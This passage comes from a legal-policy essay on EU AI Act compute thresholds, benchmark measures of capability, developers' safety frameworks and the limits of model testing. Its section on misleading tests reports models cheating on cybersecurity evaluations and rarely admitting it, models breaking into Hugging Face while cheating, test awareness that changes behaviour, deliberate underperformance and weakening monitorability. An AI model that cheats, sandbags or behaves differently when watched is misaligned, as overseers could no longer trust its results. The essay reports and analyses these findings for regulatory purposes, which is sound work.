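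Fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on selected data, gives a smaller general gain. Researchers found that it produced a statistically significant improvement in a language model's overall performance, about 2 percent, once it used 14.4 percent as much compute as the original training. They proposed that American rules count fine-tuning compute when it exceeds 15 percent of the original. The EU already counts it, but a developer could add 14.4 percent to a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and reach only about 9.2 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold of 10^25. Fine-tuning can improve a narrow skill much more, and with less compute. It used less than 10 percent of the original compute in the three families of models that the researchers plotted, one of which was tuned for mathematics.

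The Commission's guidelines only partly close the distillation loophole, because they count the compute used to generate private training data but not the compute used to train the original model. Erben and colleagues would mostly have excluded data generation too, since other developers could reuse the data and an auditor cannot easily tell which model produced it. The Commission's choice fits the Act better, because the Act's recitals name synthetic data among the methods that improve capability.

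Computation at the time of use is harder to deal with. A company that serves millions of people can rarely afford to use 1,000 times as much on each answer, but an attacker who needs only a few good answers might. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take this computation into account. Erben and colleagues would leave it out because deployers decide how much to use. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the EU, American and British schemes he compared attaches any duty to computation at the time of use, and concluded that training thresholds are useful for pre-screening but insufficient alone.

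Erben and colleagues are right that a developer cannot count computation that its customers have not done yet. A regulator can still account for it by letting a model reason at great length when testing its capabilities. This matters for products such as OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, which Epoch AI judges probably used less than 10^25 FLOP in training.

### A protein model outside the category

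ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's developer should be subject to the Act's extra safety duties. The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these ratings on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological models add little to the real risk. ESM3 may therefore be a false negative, but this has not been proven.

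Their compute figure is 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a ninth of the EU's threshold. They assign it to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, applied to the 771 billion tokens they report, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for that version and 4.5 × 10^23 for the largest, which has 98 billion parameters. The figure fits the largest version far better, especially if the developer trained on the same data more than once.

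The correction makes the case more awkward for compute thresholds, because the version in this family trained with the least compute is the easiest to misuse. Users can reach the largest version only through the developer's own service, which filters requests for safety. An attacker could copy the smallest version and run it unsupervised, and it was probably trained with far less compute than even the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

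Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would not bring ESM3 under the extra duties, because they apply only to general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, the Commission looks for models that generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 handles only proteins. But the Act lists biological sequences among the kinds of input the Commission should consider when it designates a model, which suggests that legislators did not mean to exclude biology altogether.

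Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to designate ESM3, or revise the guidelines, which it can do without new legislation. Parliament and the Council could also amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general-purpose, or governments could add biological models to the EU's export control list. Revising the guidelines seems the best first step, provided that the revision does not also cover weather models and other specialised tools. The EU could also set a separate threshold for biological data, like the 10^23 in the revoked American order. On the estimates above, that threshold would have covered the largest ESM3 model but not the version anybody can download.

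### Old models above the line

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly known models that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. Its list runs to about mid-2025 and counts all versions built on the same training run as one model. It estimated the compute of 25 of these models, and only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26 FLOP. The Claude Opus 4 estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, was speculative. Epoch AI had too little information to estimate the other eight, which include OpenAI's o3. It also listed 22 models that it thought were under 10^25 FLOP but could not rule out.

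These counts are approximate. Where a developer had published little, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, and when it checked this method against known cases, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Six of the 33 models were within 20 percent of the threshold, including Inflection-2.5, which would have been at 8.4 × 10^24 based on its developer's own comparison with GPT-4.

Many of the 33 models are now false positives, because the Act presumes they match the most advanced models and they no longer do. GPT-4, trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, matched the most advanced models when it came out in March 2023 but does not now. Its training compute has not changed, so the presumption still applies unless its provider rebuts it.

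The number of models above either line will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast between 103 and 306 models above the lower line by the end of 2028.

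### Which way to move the number

Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would then need only about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2026. A regulator that wanted to keep catching models of that ability would have to lower its threshold to that amount, which would cover a very large number of models. Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025.

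Two other considerations favour a higher threshold. As society adapts, an ability that was alarming in 2023 may become manageable. Regulators also have few people who can evaluate a model properly, so examining old models leaves them less time for new ones.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find the most advanced models, it should rise as they grow. If it is meant to find every model that can help someone make a weapon, it should fall, because that help is no less dangerous when a better model appears. The AI Act leans towards the first aim by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but the harms it names, such as lower barriers to weapons development, fit the second. The Commission's duty to keep the threshold up to date does not settle which way it should move. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu,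 gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. Better algorithms favour a lower number, while cheaper computation allows larger training runs and so favours a higher one.

Erben and colleagues chose the first aim. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and recommend raising it to 10^26, with reviews twice a year. Each review should allow for compute roughly doubling before the next. In the main text, though, they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, since a breakthrough may come between scheduled reviews. They would leave capable smaller models to the Commission's power of designation and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

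The proposal was reasonable in 2025 but may already be out of date. If Epoch AI's projection of about 30 models is right, a threshold of 10^26 will cover more models by January 2027 than the proposal was meant to cover. Raising the threshold can also exclude leading models. GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 × 10^25, would have fallen outside the presumption when it was OpenAI's largest known model.

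A formula could replace these repeated decisions, but the result depends heavily on the formula. One option in the study sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run is Grok 4's, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and the Californian company's model would escape the EU's extra duties. If the threshold had instead started at 10^25 in December 2023 and grown fivefold each year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models, it would now be about 1.25 × 10^27, more compute than any known model has used. A formula based on the largest run would also give developers a reason to exaggerate their compute, because a higher figure would exempt more models from the duties, including their own smaller ones.

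California considered tying the threshold to model performance instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This wording would have accounted for better algorithms without constant amendments. But it would have lost much of the advantage of a compute threshold, because developers would have had to predict a model's performance before they knew whether the law applied. The legislature dropped the wording before it passed the bill.

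### What the Commission has done

France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the regulatory news service MLex. On Epoch AI's list, the estimates for two models from Mistral, the leading French developer, are 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, so a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both. Some independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision, so support for the idea did not rest only on national interest.

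The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. In February 2026 an internal note made the threshold review one of the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). That order is unfortunate, because a higher threshold would leave more models for those criteria to catch. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to any change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026.

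Delay in changing the threshold has some benefit. Training usually takes two to six months, and a company planning a model just below the threshold needs to know that the threshold will not change. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds, which would not bind the regulator but would give developers some warning.

### Checking a developer's figure

A threshold also depends on developers calculating their compute honestly. They can estimate it from their hardware or from the model's design. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple design formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Hardware estimates are more sensitive to assumptions, because chips typically reach only 20 to 60 percent of their theoretical speed during training. Meta assumed 40 percent. Assuming 20 percent would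 give 1.5 × 10^25 and assuming 60 percent would give 4.5 × 10^25, both above the EU's threshold.

Across 23 models, the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A developer with estimates of 1.2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^24 would have a geometric mean of 9.8 × 10^24 and fall just below the threshold.

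Comparing the two figures can expose a careless developer, but a dishonest one can make them match. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. Ansari and Erben et al. assess several independent checks.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Developers may own their data centres or divide the work among providers, and about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe |
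| Software that recognises AI training | Whether a job was training; up to 95 percent accurate with cooperative users | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate evasion |
| Electricity use | Whether a site ran large computations for a long time | It cannot by itself distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Counters built into chips | The number of operations performed | Development could take up to four years, and wide adoption another four |
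| Whistleblowers | False reports and undeclared training runs | Someone has to come forward |

The Commission can already demand documents from providers, and the EU's whistleblower rules apply to the Act. Access to cloud records would also be useful, but it would require new legislation or voluntary cooperation. For data centres abroad, it would also require help from other governments.

Test results offer another check on reported compute. If a model performs much better than its declared compute would predict, the developer may have under-reported. The developer may also have found a more efficient way to train, in which case the report is accurate and a capable model has fallen below the threshold. An investigation would establish which explanation is correct, and the regulator needs to know in both cases.

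### Noticing that the threshold has stopped working

A regulator that examines only models above the threshold will never learn what it misses. Inspectors who visit workplaces only after accidents misjudge how common danger is for the same reason. The regulator should also test a sample of models below the threshold, some chosen at random and others for their high scores on public benchmarks. Suppose the Commission tested 500 such models and found that 24 matched the most advanced ones.

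| Threshold | Models above it | Of those, models that match the most advanced | Chance that a model above the line matches | Matching models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 4 of 24 |
| 10^26 | 25 | 16 | 64% | 8 of 24 |

On these invented figures, only the higher threshold would pass the test that the D.C. Circuit applied to the subsidence presumption in *Babbitt*, which required the proven fact to make the presumed fact more likely than not. But it would also miss twice as many capable models as the lower one. The Commission could accept that only if it actively used its power to designate models.

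Repeating the exercise every six months would show how the threshold is misclassifying models. If most models above it are ordinary and few capable ones appear below it, the threshold is too low and raising it will help. Successful rebuttals are also a sign that it is too low, and they are easier to collect. EPA similarly learned from a run of petitions by car plants that its waste listing was too broad. If capable models start to appear well below the threshold, better algorithms may be responsible, and the Commission can designate those models or, if there are too many, lower the threshold.

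Erben and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which developers stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with post-training that uses little compute. Capability would rise while total compute barely changed, so capable and ordinary models would have similar compute and no threshold could separate them. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. It would show up as a largest known training run that stays about the same size while test scores keep climbing, and as models with nearly equal compute but very different abilities. Public figures since Grok-3 resemble the first pattern, but developers now disclose so little that only a regulator with their actual compute figures could tell whether it is real.

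## Proving a dangerous capability model by model

If compute stopped separating capable models from ordinary ones, a regulator would have to examine the models themselves. Suppose that the Commission had no threshold to rely on and suspected that the Californian company's model could help criminals break into corporate networks. To prove it, the Commission would have to:

1. define the dangerous ability closely enough to test for it
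2. find or build a task that a model can complete only if it has that ability
3. make sure that the result reflects the best the model can do, with good tools, enough attempts and no refusals, which testers call elicitation
4. show that the ability would let someone cause harm outside the test, against real defences.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, spent five months designing, building and securing a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In a test published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run, while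 the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not planted a route into the network, so the models had to find their own.

For the third step, AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. It still called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had behaved in new ways that suggested further abilities. The fourth step was the weakest, because no human defenders were watching the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, though he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An authority could use this evidence to prove the ability, but it would need separate evidence about how well likely victims defend themselves.

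A failed test proves much less than a successful one. A model that succeeds on average once in ten attempts has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten tests in a row. An attacker who can try 20 times with the same model has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Even the first step is difficult when the danger is a biological weapon, because no tester can ask a volunteer to make one. Testers have to rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. Testers then have to argue about how much help is significant. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will determine whether a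 model has crossed its thresholds.

### Measuring whether a model is among the most capable

The AI Act uses an easier criterion to classify general-purpose models, which is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced ones. A regulator can apply it by comparing test scores, without working out what harm the model could do. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) set out a method for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that uses a basket of six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

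| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Signs of wear |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer academic questions with ten options each | Possibly near its ceiling in 2025 |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Not near its ceiling in February 2025, though some answers may be wrong |
| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems in a mathematics collection | One model already scored 95 percent in the researchers' trial |
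| HumanEval | Write short programs | Plausibly at its ceiling by May 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 of 500 tasks) | Fix problems in real software | OpenAI declared it no longer useful in February 2026 |
| MLE-bench (a reduced version) | Carry out machine learning engineering | Costly to run in full |

The researchers tried the method on 33 models with the first four benchmarks. They combined the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. The resulting formula multiplies each score, expressed as a fraction of 1, by a weight (3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval), then adds the results and subtracts 5.25.

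The weights look unequal mainly because scores vary more on some benchmarks than on others. With that adjusted for, each benchmark contributes 23 to 26 percent, so a simple average would rank the models in nearly the same order. The combined score captures 69 percent of the variation in the results.

The regulator then chooses a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99.

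| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

The result depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two would have qualified with o1-preview, another OpenAI model, as the reference. The researchers leave the choice of reference to the regulator because it involves law and policy as well as measurement.

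Small errors also matter near the line. Mistral Large would have reached GPT-4o's score with about 1.6 more percentage points on GPQA-diamond. When the researchers added random errors of a similar size to all the scores, the ranking barely changed, so they concluded that the method was robust. This supports the ranking as a whole, but a provider whose model is just above the line cares only about its own score and could reasonably ask for a repeat test.

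Poor elicitation can make a strong model look weak. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of its time, but it came 31st of 33 because it kept reaching its token limit before answering. On GPQA-diamond it did far worse than random guessing. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognised the fault and described their table as an illustration, but an official who saw only the total could have concluded that the model was harmless. The table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a score of 73 percent on the hardest mathematics, well above GPT-4o. This is probably one of the missing values that the researchers filled in statistically.

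To save money, the proposal would test models in stages. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The next stage excludes a model that scores below 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5, but it is unclear whether the model must score below both thresholds or just one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 35.9 and 45.2 percent, so it would be excluded only if one low score is enough. The percentages are only illustrative, but a regulator that adopted the idea would need to clarify the wording.

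#### Keeping the tests current

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. Old models would then leave the category as the reference model improved, whereas GPT-4 stays above the Act's compute threshold however far it falls behind newer models. The researchers chose GPT-4o as the reference using results from February 2025, but by July they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic.

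They would drop a benchmark once the three best models come within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule would not have caught the flaws in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which introduced the benchmark in 2024, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, as Epoch AI later reported. Models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Scores could therefore be too high or too low long before they reached the ceiling. A regulator that reviewed its basket in January 2026 would have kept using the benchmark until July.

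The researchers suggest hidden questions to guard against models that have seen the test. Hidden questions would also make it harder for providers to test their own models, so the researchers otherwise prefer public benchmarks.

Even with perfect benchmarks, the method cannot prove that a model is dangerous. According to the paper, it needs only the differences between models, not each model's best performance. That suits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with one another. But if the Commission wanted to show that a model could help someone make a pathogen, a high score in mathematics and programming would be only indirect evidence.

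### When a developer cannot rule out the danger

AI companies test for dangerous abilities under their own safety frameworks, and they have often had to act on inconclusive results. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which are meant to prevent theft of the model and its use in making weapons. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2, according to its report on the two models.

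Opus 4 had not been shown to cross the threshold for the stronger protections, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explained. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (to *Time*, quoted in Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*). Anthropic called its decision "precautionary and provisional", according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

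OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and operate software for its user. It treated the model as having "High" biological capability under its own framework and applied the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies had in effect adopted a rebuttable presumption against themselves. They put the burden of persuasion on whoever argued that the model was safe, so an inconclusive test led to stronger protection. This makes sense when unnecessary protection blocks some legitimate questions from biologists but too little could help someone start an epidemic. The weakness is that the company decides how close a model must be to the danger threshold to trigger stronger protection, and it can also rewrite the framework.

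Anthropic has since done so. The version in force since 8 July 2026 no longer organises its recommendations around safety levels. It recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. The burden still rests on the developer, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development. It commits instead to a separate, less demanding plan, which includes keeping protections at least as strong as Level 3 for models that could help with known kinds of weapon. It would prefer independent bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether they are good enough.

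#### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a case of that kind only above the threshold. A legislature could likewise apply a duty to models near a threshold, which would avoid disputes over whether they had crossed it.

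Under the current policy, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes *or expects* AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and AI's contribution to research plausibly explains much of the difference. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean fitting two such years into one, for about 81-fold progress.

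In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the evidence with access to the unredacted report and calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the "early-warning" threshold but posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. Because the factor is so close to 2, whether the models crossed the threshold depends on how one measures progress, but METR's view of the danger was the same either way.

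On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to cross the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going.

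The best reason to act on a forecast is that measurements arrive late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is months old, and Anthropic acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration until afterwards. But forecasts are hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic's filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration it expects, and the company removed its forecasts for future models from what METR could publish. Few people will object when a developer forecasts that it will cross a threshold, but a forecast that it will stay below one is more difficult for a regulator to handle. Forecasts of training compute are easier, because the Commission can check them against the developer's hardware.

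### Why a test result can mislead

A test can overstate what a model can do if the model cheats. In 2026, AISI checked whether five leading models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Every one of them did, and few owned up when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were also trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A tester who looked only at the final score might have credited them with solving the intended problem. The models still showed a dangerous ability by breaking into another company's systems.

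Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. This matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes using tools that read a model's internal states, and found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The published figures do not show whether the model then behaved better or worse, as cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), so a regulator cannot correct the results for test awareness.

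The direction can be surprising. OpenAI researchers compared six models' willingness to respect warnings in a test with their behaviour in similar real tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports these results:

| | In the test | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
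| How often models respected warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points less often than in real use | More often, for all six models |

The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning in 61.3 percent of attempts. Those that thought the test was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions hidden in the text did so in only 22.8 percent, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample.

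Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. Such a test can therefore help to rank models even when it poorly estimates how often each one misbehaves. That is enough to compare a new model with GPT-4o, but a court deciding whether a model would probably cause harm would need an accurate estimate. The study measured behaviour, not ability, but a model's effort on an ability test could also depend on what it infers the tester wants.

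#### Deliberate underperformance

A provider may want its model to score low to avoid the extra duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation will discourage this, because customers associate low benchmark scores with a poor product. They would also forbid providers from training on the test questions, and let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator gets a much higher score by the same method.

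Concern for reputation is a reasonable safeguard against developers understating their models' abilities on general benchmarks, but it would encourage them to do so on tests of weapons knowledge. No ordinary customer will leave because a model is bad at designing pathogens, and a low score makes the developer look responsible. An authority that depends on such tests would need to run some of them itself.

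A low score can also come from carelessness. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its own evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the models. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly because short deadlines had led to rushed work. A regulator that demanded frequent tests could face the same trade-off between frequency and quality.

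A model might also hide an ability without its developer's knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' covert abilities may be stronger, and test awareness more common, than the company believes.

#### Abilities found after release

A test before release covers the model with the tools and techniques available at the time. Users may later connect the model to better software or let it work on a problem for longer. If its weights are public, they may also train it further. Such training can be cheap, as it was for the small model that improved sharply at school mathematics. The earlier test result would then be evidence about a different system.

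One response is to watch models in use and retest them when something unexpected happens. This depends on monitors, which are often other AI models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI paper, found that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour were weakening, some faster than expected.

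These problems cast more doubt on a model's failure in a test than on its success. If AISI watches a model take over a network and checks that it did not cheat, the model clearly can do so under those conditions. If the model fails, the tester has to rule out poor elicitation, bad luck, deliberate underperformance and the possibility that better tools next year would let it succeed before concluding that the ability is missing. Tests are therefore more useful to a regulator who must prove that a model has an ability than to a developer who must prove that it doesn't.

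### Who would do the testing

In Europe this work would fall to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Stan reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. The Centre for the Governance of AI expects 103 to 306 models to be above the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. If the unit did not grow, that would be about 3 to 8.5 models for each member of staff, including managers and lawyers. AISI needed five months to build a single cyber test, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

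The AI Office can reuse tests and borrow from other institutes, so proving capability is somewhat less difficult than the figures suggest. But under case-by-case proof, it would also have to decide which models to test first, and compute is a convenient proxy for making that choice, even if it has no legal effect.

On 29 August the Office sent two sets of binding requests for information, according to Mondaq. One set asked providers about the safety and security of their models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

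The second group was much easier to identify. An official can see on a website that a summary is missing, whereas finding a dangerous ability takes a laboratory, a working copy of the model and a lot of time. The first set of requests shifts some of that work to providers, who have to hand over the evaluations they have already commissioned. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, gives a misleading answer or obstructs an evaluation.

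Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the Office that the model's provider has broken the Act, and a well-documented complaint can be enough to open an inquiry. Because these companies see how the model behaves in real work, they can provide useful evidence of abilities that nobody found before release.

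## Choosing between a presumption and case-by-case proof

Drafters are tempted to presume a dangerous ability from a documentation breach because a missing document is much easier to prove than the ability itself. The presumption saves work but leads to some wrong results, and the drafter has to decide whether the saving justifies them.

### Deciding before or after people act

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two ways of writing a law. A rule's content is set before people act, as in a requirement to fit a guard to a press. With a standard, such as a requirement to keep the press "reasonably safe", a court decides much of the content afterwards, when it applies the law. Per se rules and conclusive presumptions are rules in this sense, and case-by-case proof applies a standard. A rebuttable presumption starts as a rule and gives way to a standard when the violator contests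 it.

A rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to study the danger beforehand. It saves money later because courts don't have to go over the danger again at each hearing, and owners who never go to court spend less on advice about what the law requires. The choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a proper study of press guards costs $600,000 and a hearing about one press costs $2,000. The study pays for itself after 300 hearings. If 10,000 owners would each have spent $100 on legal advice about the standard, the rule is cheaper before the first hearing. If the country has only five machines of some type, a study of them would probably be a waste.

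On this reasoning alone, AI looks better suited to case-by-case proof than power presses do. Only a few dozen models were likely to exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and any study of them goes out of date quickly. Other considerations, such as the size of the possible harm, favour a rule.

Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A rule can have many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely. If a rule requiring guards on presses penalises an owner whose press is behind a locked door, the drafter can exempt locked rooms and still avoid a hearing for every other press. A separate compute threshold for biological data refines a rule in the same way.

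No list of exceptions will cover every harmless case. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrates the problem with a restaurant that bans dogs because some of them annoy customers. The ban also keeps out quiet dogs, while noisy children are let in. If the manager may ignore the ban whenever a dog seems quiet, the manager's judgement effectively replaces it. A rule constrains decisions only if it applies even in some cases where it gives the wrong result. Schauer thought those wrong results worth accepting where there is reason to distrust the judgement of whoever would otherwise decide. A drafter considering an exception should therefore ask who will apply it, and how well.

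### What favours each form

Five considerations do most to decide between the forms.

| Consideration | Favours a conclusive rule | Favours a rebuttable presumption | Favours case-by-case proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the proxy | Nearly all violators are dangerous | Most are, and good evidence can identify the exceptions | The breach says little about danger |
| Who holds the evidence | Nobody can get it at a reasonable cost | The violator | The authority can get it easily |
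| Cost of each error | Burdening a safe violator costs little, and missing a dangerous one costs a lot | Both errors are expensive | Burdening a safe violator costs a lot, as with prison or closure |
| Whether harm can be undone | No, and it may come before a hearing ends | No, but precautions can apply during the dispute | Yes, by repair or compensation |
| Cost of a hearing | High compared with the cost of the precaution | Moderate, and few violators will ask for one | Low, or cases are rare |

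These considerations often conflict. Road deaths are irreversible, which favours a conclusive limit on cannabis in drivers' blood, but the THC level is a poor sign of impairment. However serious the harm, such a limit will miss many impaired drivers and penalise sober ones. The drafter needs a better measurement or has to let the prosecution prove impairment from the driver's behaviour.

A rebuttable presumption also depends on the violator being able to produce evidence against it. If a coal operator had to prove that one dusty shift would never contribute to a miner's illness, it would nearly always lose, and the presumption would be conclusive in practice. If the violator can rebut the presumption with a cheap expert report that nobody checks, the presumption differs little from case-by-case proof.

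### Rivers before and after 1972

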